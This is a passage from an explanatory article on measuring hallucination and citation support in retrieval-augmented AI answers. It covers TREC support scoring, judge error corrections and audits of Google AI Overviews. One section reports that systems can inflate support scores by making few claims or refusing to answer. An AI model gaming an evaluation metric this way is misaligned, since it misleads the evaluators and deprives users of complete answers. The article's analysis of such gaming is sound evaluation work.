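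In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later turns. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the fields that required citations but fell in coding, probably because the follow-up questions there narrowed from building a program to fixing one part of it.

In May 2026, HalluHard's site still listed Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with search, as the strongest configurations. Its summary gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for the two together, which is too low for GPT-5.2. The site repeats the finding that search reduces bad references but that models still struggle to describe their sources accurately. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several stronger ones, so these rates are probably out of date. Newer models may also gain more or less from search than these two.

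## How support scores go wrong

Even a perfect judge of support would pass some answers that are supported but false or useless, and fail some good answers that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. Real judges also make errors in judging support, but evaluators can measure these mistakes and partly correct for them.

### Faithful to a bad source

The Marrow Lane answer "1961" gets the maximum support score because it repeats the old leaflet's mistake. The score is still useful to the developer because it shows that the error came from the source or the search, not from the writing of the answer.

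Outdated pages are harder to judge. Suppose a page from 2023 gives a museum's entry fee as $8, and the fee has since gone up. The claim "the fee was $8 in 2023" is supported and true, but "the fee is $8" is false, and a judge that ignores the page's date will still mark it as supported. Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support ties each claim to a particular time, so a judge that follows it should check whether the page is recent enough, but may be unable to if it receives only the page's text.

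Some users accept this weakness. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, prefers faithful answers for academic search even when the source is wrong, because a researcher can check the citation. One user of Undermind, a tool for finding papers, told Tay that the tool had relied on an abstract containing false statements, but the user did not mind because the error was easy to trace. This preference is reasonable for a researcher who reads the papers anyway, but less so for someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and never opens the link.

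### Passing by saying little

A system can raise its support score by making fewer claims, or only safe ones. In 2025, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, measured both support and completeness (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Systems answered long questions in up to 400 words and cited passages for each sentence. NIST's assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and gave 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. On a partly different set of questions, they also counted how many of the essential facts each answer fully covered.

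Choosing a system by its support score alone can mean choosing one that leaves out most of the essential facts. The system with the best support score, 0.84, covered only 6% of them, the lowest share among the 20 systems whose completeness the assessors checked by hand. The most complete system covered 39% and scored 0.36 on support.

In the extreme case, a system can get a high support score by refusing to answer. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested GPT-4o-mini on 250 questions. The model scored 0.978 on faithfulness without any passages, but only 0.893 to 0.902 with passages from five different retrieval methods. This is because DeepEval, which produced the scores, penalizes only contradictions, and without passages there is nothing to contradict. On a separate measure of whether the answers addressed the questions, the model scored 0.287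 without passages and 0.658 to 0.701 with them.

The instruction to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents lacked enough evidence may have helped too, since some of the answers written without passages were probably refusals. Under the stricter RAGAS rule, any claim made without passages would have failed, and a refusal would have had no score.

One remedy is to report refusals separately for questions that the evidence can and can't answer, as LIT-RAGBench does.

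### True claims that no passage states

Support checks also fail some true claims. In one of Tay's examples, the retrieved passage gives the Eiffel Tower's height and the year it was completed, and the system answers that the tower is in Paris. The passage doesn't mention Paris, so a strict judge counts the answer as a hallucination. Few readers would object to this answer, though they might object to an obscure detail that the passage didn't mention.

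In RAGTruth, a collection of answers with hallucinations marked by hand, a model describing a restaurant might say that it accepts credit cards when the data it was given didn't mention payment. RAGTruth labels such statements as hallucinations but tags those that may be true as "implicit_true", so anyone using the collection can compute the hallucination rate with or without them. An exemption for common knowledge would be harder to apply because, as Tay points out, what is obvious to a doctor may not be obvious to a patient.

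Both a question-answering system and the judge scoring it have to decide which inferences the evidence supports. If the judge's instructions don't specify this, the score will depend on how that judge tends to treat such inferences. Some, such as the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* films, are borderline, and a system that avoids doubtful inferences may also avoid good ones. When Tay asked several tools whether a search method would retrieve more papers coauthored by men, most said yes, although the source was about gendered concepts in the text of papers and did not look at who wrote them. Google's NotebookLM was the first tool Tay saw avoid this mistake. But when a source gave the date on which Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister of Singapore, NotebookLM could not conclude that he was born before that date, while GPT-4o could.

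### How often people and models agree

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares verdicts from NIST's assessors and GPT-4o on the same sentences, taken from the answers of 45 systems. On the 22 topics where the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, the two agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentences. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

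| Verdict | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o gave higher support ratings than the assessors, mostly because it often rated sentences "partial" that the assessors rated "none". If only full support counts as a pass, agreement rises to about 74%. GPT-4o then passes about 74% of the sentences the assessors passed and rejects about 73% of those they rejected.

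On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may come from assessors deferring to the verdict they saw, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right.

The assessors also made mistakes. Another person rejudged 537 of the cases where they and GPT-4o disagreed. On topics the assessors had judged without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessors 31%. The assessors had sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o made other errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing or overlooking the end of a sentence. This check relied on one person and covered only disagreements, but it suggests that the 56% figure understates GPT-4o's accuracy.

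In 2025, TREC's model judge was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. It gave almost every system a higher support score than the human assessors did. Upadhyay and colleagues consider it a reliable substitute for the assessors when comparing systems, because its overall ranking was close to theirs. But some pairs of systems swapped places. For example, the assessors gave the system gpt41 a score of 0.54 and hltcoe-gpt5.searcher 0.41, while GPT-OSS 120B gave them 0.60 and 0.68. These scores are based on only 17 questions, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

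A developer's own judge can give even higher scores. In *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, Wu, Ko and colleagues used a model to score their system's sentences from 1 to 5. The model gave 83% of the sentences a 4 or 5, and 99% at least a 3. NIST's assessors gave the same system about 0.30 out of 1 for its citations. The two tests differ, since the assessors read only the first cited passage and the model read all of them together. But the system had also used a model to choose which citations to keep, so a model judge was likely to score them highly.

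### The same scorer on different data

An automatic scorer that works well on one kind of answer may do badly on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 claims from four datasets, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supported each claim. The scorers included word overlap, several measures of similarity in meaning, two natural language inference models and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

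They measured each scorer's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scorer gets 1. The table shows four of the eight scorers and Claude Opus 4.8, which they tested separately as a judge.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
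| BERTScore (similarity in meaning) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Natural language inference | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| *Average length of evidence, in words* | *103* | *321* | *82* | *174* |

The inference model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but barely better than guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore did the reverse. None of the eight stayed within the margin of error of the best scorer on all four datasets. Ding and colleagues then tried eight other datasets, where the best scorer was one of four depending on the dataset, and the same inference model's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

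Results on some datasets were also a poor guide to which scorer to use on another. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.172 below that of the best scorer for that dataset. Using MiniCheck on all four would have reduced this gap to 0.044, but they could identify it as the safest choice only after seeing all four results. They recommend testing scorers on labeled examples from the data of interest. They did not test whether a bad choice of scorer would change the ranking of complete question-answering systems.

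Claude Opus 4.8's performance never fell close to chance. But it returned no valid score for 72 of the 480 claims it received, and it cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers. It was also given only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence, which would cut off part of a typical LFQA source, so its LFQA result may understate its ability.

Agreement between models can't replace human labels. When Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims, the models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but with people at only about 0.47. They matched the human labels on about nine in ten claims from AttributedQA but only about six in ten from ExpertQA.

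### Claim splitting, long evidence and prior knowledge

How an evaluator splits an answer into claims affects the judge's mistakes as well as how the score is calculated. A judge may pass a compound claim because the evidence supports most of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives a biomedical example with three parts, in which strong evidence for two parts hid a problem with the third, which stated the direction of an effect on neurons. Judging the parts separately gave the right verdict.

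Splitting a sentence into claims can also introduce errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and a supported sentence is split into four claims that must all pass, the sentence fails about 19% of the time when the errors are independent. *DecMetrics* (2025) found that splitting slightly lowered the performance of several fact-checkers under this all-must-pass rule, and attributed this to minor details that were hard to verify. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that forcing each claim into a fixed six-part frame broke short claims into pieces too vague to check. Splitting a claim into only as many facts as it contained avoided this.

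People who label whole answers may not require every sentence to pass, even when the benchmark assumes they do. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They then tested whether the human label for the whole summary followed the average of the sentence verdicts or the lowest one. The average fit better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. People seem to have passed some summaries because most of the sentences were fine.

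Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models flagged something as unsupported. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark. In a sample of them, a person reread the 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. A judge can therefore match human labels closely by accepting the same unsupported claims, so it is safer to test a judge on labels for single claims.

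Long evidence seems to make support scores less accurate, but Ding and colleagues could not isolate its effect. The inference model did worst on LFQA, which had the longest evidence. It was the best of the eight scorers on HAGRID, which also has long answers but short quoted evidence. This suggests that the problem is the length of the evidence rather than the length of the answer. However, doubling the amount of text the model could read did not help on LFQA. The model also scored 0.93 on AttributedQA but 0.60 on ExpertQA, although their evidence is similar in length, so something else about the datasets must matter as well.

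A judge may also rely on prior knowledge instead of the cited passage. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some assessors did this. One assessor marked a sentence about Taylor Swift's relationship with Harry Styles as fully supported, although the cited passage did not support it. A model judge could similarly pass the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris when the passage doesn't say so. *Judging Against the Reference*, described earlier, found that model graders sometimes ignored false references that conflicted with their training. A support judge that did the same would pass true claims that the evidence lacks and reject claims that accurately repeat a false source. Its score would drift toward measuring whether claims agree with its training. Evaluators can test for this by pairing well-known facts with passages that don't mention them and counting how many the judge passes.

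### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, simple algebra gives a better estimate of the true rate. Let p be the true share of supported claims and q the share that the judge passes. Let se, the judge's sensitivity, be the share of supported claims it passes, and sp, its specificity, the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The judge passes some supported claims correctly and some unsupported claims by mistake, so

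q = se · p + (1 − sp) · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating prevalence from imperfect tests.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of all claims, including 95% of supported claims (se = 0.95), and fails 70% of unsupported claims (sp = 0.70). The true share of supported claims is then p = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. Out of 1,000 claims, about 769 are supported, and the judge passes 731 of them. It also passes 69 of the 231 unsupported claims, for a total of 800. About 23% of claims are therefore unsupported, although the judge fails only 20%.

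With this judge, the observed pass rate is too high when the true rate is below about 86% and too low when it is above that. For a very accurate system, most of the apparent hallucinations may be the judge's mistakes. If only 2% of claims are unsupported, this judge rejects 6.3% of all claims, because it wrongly rejects one in twenty of the supported claims.

An imperfect judge also makes systems look more alike. The measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by se + sp − 1, so a 10-point gap appears as 6.5 points with this judge. With the figures calculated above for GPT-4o at TREC 2024, the same gap would appear as about 5 points.

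The correction adds uncertainty because se and sp are estimates. Suppose the 80% comes from 1,000 claims, and the evaluator measured se and sp on 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims with human labels. Ignoring the judge's errors would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.775 to 0.825, which excludes the corrected estimate of 0.77. Lee and colleagues' formula gives about 0.70 to 0.85. Judging more claims would narrow this second interval only a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small labeled set.

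*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when se + sp − 1 is small. At zero, the judge passes supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, so no formula can recover the true share of supported claims from its verdicts.

### Why the labeled claims must resemble the real ones

The correction works even if the labeled set has a different share of supported claims from the answers under test, but it assumes that se and sp are the same in both. This assumption often fails because some unsupported claims are much easier to spot than others. A judge might reject 95% of claims that name the wrong person but only 60% of those that slightly overstate a finding. If an evaluator measures sp on the first kind and then applies the judge to answers whose unsupported claims are of the second kind, with se at 0.95 for both sets, the correction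 changes an observed pass rate of 80% to 83%. The true rate is 73%, so the correction moves the estimate further from the truth.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows that a judge's error rate can vary widely between datasets. The judge decided whether the products and places a model recommended were in a given catalog. It was wrong on 2.3% of items from MovieLens, 7.5% from Yelp and 21.8% from Amazon. The MovieLens sample contained only three items that were not in the catalog, far too few to measure how well the judge rejected them. After correction, three of the four MovieLens rates fell below zero.

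The same problem arises when an evaluator reuses one set of error rates for several systems. A newer model may make fewer obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be harder for the judge to catch. The mix of cases also matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, points out that error rates from a convenience sample are misleading if difficult items count for more in the real measurement.

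The safest approach is to draw the labeled claims at random from the answers under test, using the same evidence set and the same method of splitting answers into claims. If unsupported claims are rare, the evaluator may need to label extra ones to estimate sp. Labelers should not see the judge's verdicts first, since that could make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### When a check finds no errors

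Finding no errors in a sample does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives approximately

e = 3 / n

If a check of 30 claims finds no errors, an error rate of up to about 10% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 claims, the limit falls to about 1%. The claims need to be a random sample, and they should come from different answers, because errors in one answer tend to occur together.

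The rule also assumes that the judge catches every error. If it catches only a share c of them, the limit rises to 3/(cn). For a judge that catches 70% of unsupported claims, a clean result on 100 claims is consistent with an error rate of up to about 4.3%. For one that catches 20%, the limit is 15%. If nobody has measured c, the limit can't be calculated. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a model judge that monitored transaction agents and missed most of their failures. If such a judge reports a failure rate of 0%, we can't infer anything about the true rate until people check some of the cases.

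The same limit applies when testing the judge. A judge that correctly rejects all 20 unsupported claims in a test may still accept about 14% of unsupported claims in use.

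## How often correct answers lack support

Judges' mistakes aside, an answer can be correct or not, and fully supported by its evidence set or not. The Marrow Lane answers cover all four combinations:

| | Fully supported | Not fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "1962", from passage A | "1962", from the leaflet that gives 1961; "1962, designed by Anna Berg", from passage A |
| **Not correct** | "1961", from the leaflet | "1964", from passage A |

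Developers often publish a rate for correctness or a rate for support, and sometimes both. Even both rates together don't give the share of answers in each combination of correct or incorrect and supported or unsupported.

### What two separate rates leave open

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, s the share that are fully supported, and b the share that are both. The other three cells are then

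correct only = c − b

fully supported only = s − b

neither = 1 − c − s + b

None of these can be negative, so

max(0, c + s − 1) ≤ b ≤ min(c, s)

If 90% of a system's answers are correct and 60% are fully supported, between 50% and 60% are both correct and fully supported. The table shows the two extremes and the result if correctness and support are independent.

| | Most overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
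|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| Correct only | 30% | 36% | 40% |
| Fully supported only | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 4% | 0% |

The published rates of wrong answers and unsupported answers don't show how much the two groups overlap. At one extreme, every wrong answer also lacks support, and a developer would fix the model. At the other, every wrong answer accurately repeats a mistaken source, and the developer would fix the search instead.

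In this example the range for b is 10 points wide, which is the share of wrong answers. The range is therefore narrow when a system is accurate, but for a system with 50% on both measures, b could be anything from 0% to 50%. The bounds require both rates to come from the same answers, so they don't apply to an accuracy score from SimpleQA and a support score from ordinary ChatGPT prompts.

### Oumi's audit of AI Overviews

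The most widely reported test of both correctness and support on the same answers examined Google's AI Overviews, summaries written by a Gemini model that appear above the search results and link to web pages. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building custom AI models, ran the test at the request of the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026.

An automated browser entered each SimpleQA question into Google, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which a model converted to text. If no overview appeared, the browser waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. It then downloaded the linked pages. Most links pointed to a specific passage, which the software extracted. GPT-5 compared the overview with the reference answer, and Oumi's own HallOumi++ checked whether the cited sources supported each sentence of the overview.

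The first round took place in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and the second in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times report, gives the main results. Correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully back also rose, from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives most of the four cells:

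| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Oumi's own figure for correct and fully supported overviews in the second round is 39%, and rounding can explain the difference. Accuracy rose by 6 points between the rounds, while the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell by about 14 points. The published figures don't show how many of the wrong answers, which were 9% of the total, were fully supported, so between 39% and 48% of all overviews in February were fully supported. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

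Two of the reported cases illustrate these cells. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that correctly gave the age at which the former baseball pitcher Dick Drago died but gave the wrong date of death. A grader with only the age as its reference answer would mark this correct. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, another overview wrongly said there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him.

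Another case is harder to classify. An overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year is 1986. One of the overview's three links went to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

The Miami Herald also reports a false answer that its source supports, though this example did not come from the audit. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had won an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google ranked him first among technology journalists who eat hot dogs competitively and cited his win.

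### What the 56% includes

GPT-5 checked each overview for one fact, while HallOumi++ checked everything in the overview, so a single unsupported detail is enough to put an overview among the 56%, even if its answer is correct and well sourced. The 56% is therefore not the share of correct answers that a user could not verify. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* comes close to reading it that way when it says that there is often no way to verify an answer from the source Google provides.

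The evidence set was also narrow. Oumi assumed that Gemini had worked from the quoted fragments, page titles and addresses. A claim could fail if the supporting text was two paragraphs below the fragment, even though a reader who opened the link would find it. Oumi acknowledges that Google may use other text from the cited pages, or sources that the overview doesn't list, so a claim that Gemini copied accurately could still count as unsupported.

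Oumi's results include only overviews whose citations all pointed to fragments that its software could find, and it doesn't say how many of the 4,326 searches that left. An overview with many citations was more likely to have at least one that failed this test, so the remaining overviews probably had fewer citations than usual. It's unclear whether that raised or lowered the support rate.

The increase from 37% to 56% is better evidence than either figure alone, because Oumi compared the two rounds on questions for which both had usable overviews. But longer overviews could explain the increase. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, 34% of four-claim overviews lack full support, compared with 57% of eight-claim overviews. Doubling the number of claims would therefore produce an increase of about this size, even if Gemini 3 supported each claim as well as Gemini 2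 had. A change in how Google selects fragments could have a similar effect.

The results also depend on the accuracy of the judge, HallOumi. A person checked its verdicts on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample was small and contained no inaccurate overviews. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders could not repeat the check.

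In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) were able to test the older public version against human coders on 100 statements from overviews about health, and it was too strict. It accepted 51 of the 67 statements the coders found supported and rejected 30 of the 33 they found unsupported. If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates, the standard correction for judge error would raise the share of supported claims from 67% to 86%. Oumi describes HallOumi++ as more accurate, and its own hand check found far fewer errors, so 86% is not an estimate of the true rate. But the range of possible rates is wide, and Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because its account of the audit also advertises the platform where customers can build similar detectors.

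### Google's objections

Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". The company said that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and does not reflect what people search for. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, reports the further objection that the study used one AI to grade another.

Errors in the reference answers affect the accuracy figure but have little effect on the finding about support. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected subset, are within about 3% of each other. Even if every answer that GPT-5 marked wrong was actually right, at most 48% of overviews could have been both correct and fully supported.

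The complaint about the questions is stronger. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and OpenAI meant it for models without web access, as The Decoder points out. Perhaps few pages cover such obscure facts, which would make good citations harder to find. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid". He also defended typing questions into the ordinary search page, because Google offers researchers no better access.

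Oumi answered the objection about AI judges by saying that their use is universal, including at Google. That is true, and Google's FACTS tests rely on model judges. But common use doesn't show how accurate HallOumi++ is, and the hand check is too small to settle it.

The widely repeated figure of tens of millions of wrong Google answers an hour does not follow from the audit. The New York Times calculated it from Google's five trillion searches a year, assuming that every search shows an overview. In a separate sample of trending searches, described below, only 13.7% did. At that rate, and with 9% of overviews wrong, the total would be about 7 million an hour. Trending searches aren't typical of all searches, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

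### Why another audit found one claim in nine

In November, Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources, a third of the rate that Oumi found. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), who ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 overviews.

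Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split each overview into claims, about 13 on average. It then compared every claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page states it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague: pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; a source gave that time for 2025 |
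| Ambiguous: pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page says 2023 |
| Incorrect: a page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the page describes a flyby |
| Omitted: no page mentions it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, yet only 41.9% of the overviews were fully supported, which is within the 39% to 48% range for Oumi's second round. The two audits' results differ for individual claims but are roughly the same for whole overviews. Some of that similarity is coincidence, because the audits used different questions, evidence and judges.

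Several design differences lower the rate of unsupported statements per claim. Xu and colleagues used whole pages, so a claim could find support outside the quoted fragment. They also pooled the pages, so the support didn't have to come from the page cited next to the claim. They counted vague support as support, but this matters less, since counting those claims as unsupported would raise the unsupported share only to 15.4%.

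How the text is split may matter more. HallOumi++ judged whole sentences, so a sentence with three facts fails if any one of them is unsupported. If 11% of single facts are unsupported and errors are independent, almost 30% of three-fact sentences contain at least one unsupported fact. Real errors cluster, so the effect is probably smaller, but it could account for much of the difference between 11% and 33%.

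The searches also differed from SimpleQA's questions. About half were about sports and another 15% about entertainment, on topics in the news that week. Many pages cover a recent game, while SimpleQA's questions are often about facts that few pages mention.

Two problems with the data make 11.0% look too high. Xu and colleagues did not download social media posts or videos, which made up 14% of the citations. If those posts and videos supported every claim marked incorrect or omitted in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. They also downloaded pages hours or days after the overview appeared. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims passed, because the forecast on the page had changed by then.

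A third problem, by contrast, may hide unsupported claims in some of the overviews that count as fully supported. Two annotators checked 100 overviews and found that Grok had missed about 17% of the facts, and that 62 overviews contained at least one missed fact. Nobody compared those facts with the sources.

### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues found much worse support in September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and obtained 3,474 usable overviews. Only 47.1% of the cited statements they could check were supported by the cited pages. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness raised this to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

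| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA | Trending searches | Health conversations |
| Date in 2026 | February | March to April | September |
| Evidence set | Quoted fragments | Full text of all cited pages | Full text of the pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Public HallOumi |
| Supported | 67% of claims | 89% of claims | 47% of cited statements, 57% corrected |

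In Xu and colleagues' study, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. Their health sample came from only 74 overviews of trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient. Agnoli and colleagues also required the support to come from the citation attached to the statement. When they looked only at short questions without follow-ups, the uncorrected rate rose from 47.1% to 49.9%, so question length does not seem to be the main reason for the difference between the studies. The main reason may be that they used different judges and evidence rules.

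They also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews as medical answers, using a rubric that physicians had written for each question. The correlation between an overview's share of supported statements and its score for accuracy and completeness was practically zero (0.01), and overviews without any citation scored about as well as the rest.

This is weak evidence that correctness and support are independent, which would put the overlap near c × s. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% for stating something wrong. An overview can be faithful to its sources and still leave out warning signs that a physician wanted to see. The result therefore doesn't show whether unsupported statements are false more often than supported ones.

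An earlier test of chatbots also found a large gap between the share of statements that lacked support and the share of responses that contained such a statement. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup and used it to test seven models, with 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If statements had failed independently at that rate, about half of responses with only two statements would contain an unsupported one, and the share would be higher for longer responses, so the failures were probably concentrated in some responses.

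SourceCheckup does not compare answers with a reference, so its results can't fill the four cells. A response that fails its check might still be good medical advice. The models it tested are also old, so its rates are weak evidence about current products.

### Correct answers from inadequate passages

The audits start from an answer and look for its support. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether the passages contained enough to answer the question. They call the context sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question follows from the passages, so the judge needs neither the system's answer nor the reference answer.

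For example, the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, it becomes sufficient. A passage with the wrong answer can also be sufficient, so the old leaflet would be sufficient for the Marrow Lane question.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions from three benchmarks by this rule, then gave the passages to several models and graded the answers against the references. When the context was insufficient, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time. Apart from labeling errors, these correct answers all lacked full support.

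Labeling errors explain only a small part. On 115 examples with human labels, the published accuracy rates imply that Gemini put 53 in the insufficient group and that about 4 of those were really sufficient. Joren and colleagues list several other reasons:

- A yes-or-no question gives a guess a 50% chance, and a choice between two bands does the same.
- The passages may supply part of the chain. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages said that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, and the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.
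- The question may be ambiguous, and the model may guess the intended meaning.
- The model may know the answer from training.

They believe that knowledge from training explains most of these cases. But models also answered some questions correctly when given inadequate passages and incorrectly when given none, so partial evidence must help sometimes.

The passages also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of the additional answers were right and some were wrong, which helps explain how search can increase the number of both correct and unsupported answers.

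Later agents, tested on harder questions, did much worse when the evidence was inadequate. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment described earlier, they rarely found the answer once the supporting documents were removed, because the answers to those questions are hard to guess. The share of correct answers that lack support therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's questions, and the range of 35% to 62% does not apply to systems with search in general.

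### Memory, poor citation and extra claims

A correct answer can fail the support check for three main reasons, each needing a different fix. An evaluator with all the retrieved text could tell them apart by first checking the claim that answers the question. If the cited pages support that claim, the answer failed because of extra claims, such as "designed by Anna Berg" in "1962, designed by Anna Berg". If only an uncited retrieved page supports it, the model failed to cite the right page. If no retrieved page supports it, the model must have reached the answer from memory, by inference or by luck.

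None of the audits did all of this. Oumi's judge has labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge", but the published results combine them. As a rough estimate, if the claim that answers the question is supported 67% of the time, like the average claim, then 33% of correct overviews would lack support for the answer itself. Extra claims would account for the other 23 of the 56 points. Their share is probably larger, because Google searches for pages about the question, not about the additional details.

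Xu and colleagues classified the failures but couldn't determine their causes. Of the 11.0 points, 4.1 are claims that conflict with a cited page or on which the cited pages disagree. The other 7.0 are claims that no downloaded page mentions. These could come from the model's memory, from pages that Google read but didn't cite, or from the social media posts that the researchers didn't download. The researchers also had no reference answers, so they can't tell whether a claim is the answer to the search or an extra detail.

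In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely on memory, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterward, but they did not test either explanation. SourceCheckup's published rates are not broken down by cause. In the sufficient-context experiments, the researchers supplied the passages and graded only the answer, so the whole gap comes from memory, inference, luck and the labeling errors, not from citations or extra claims.

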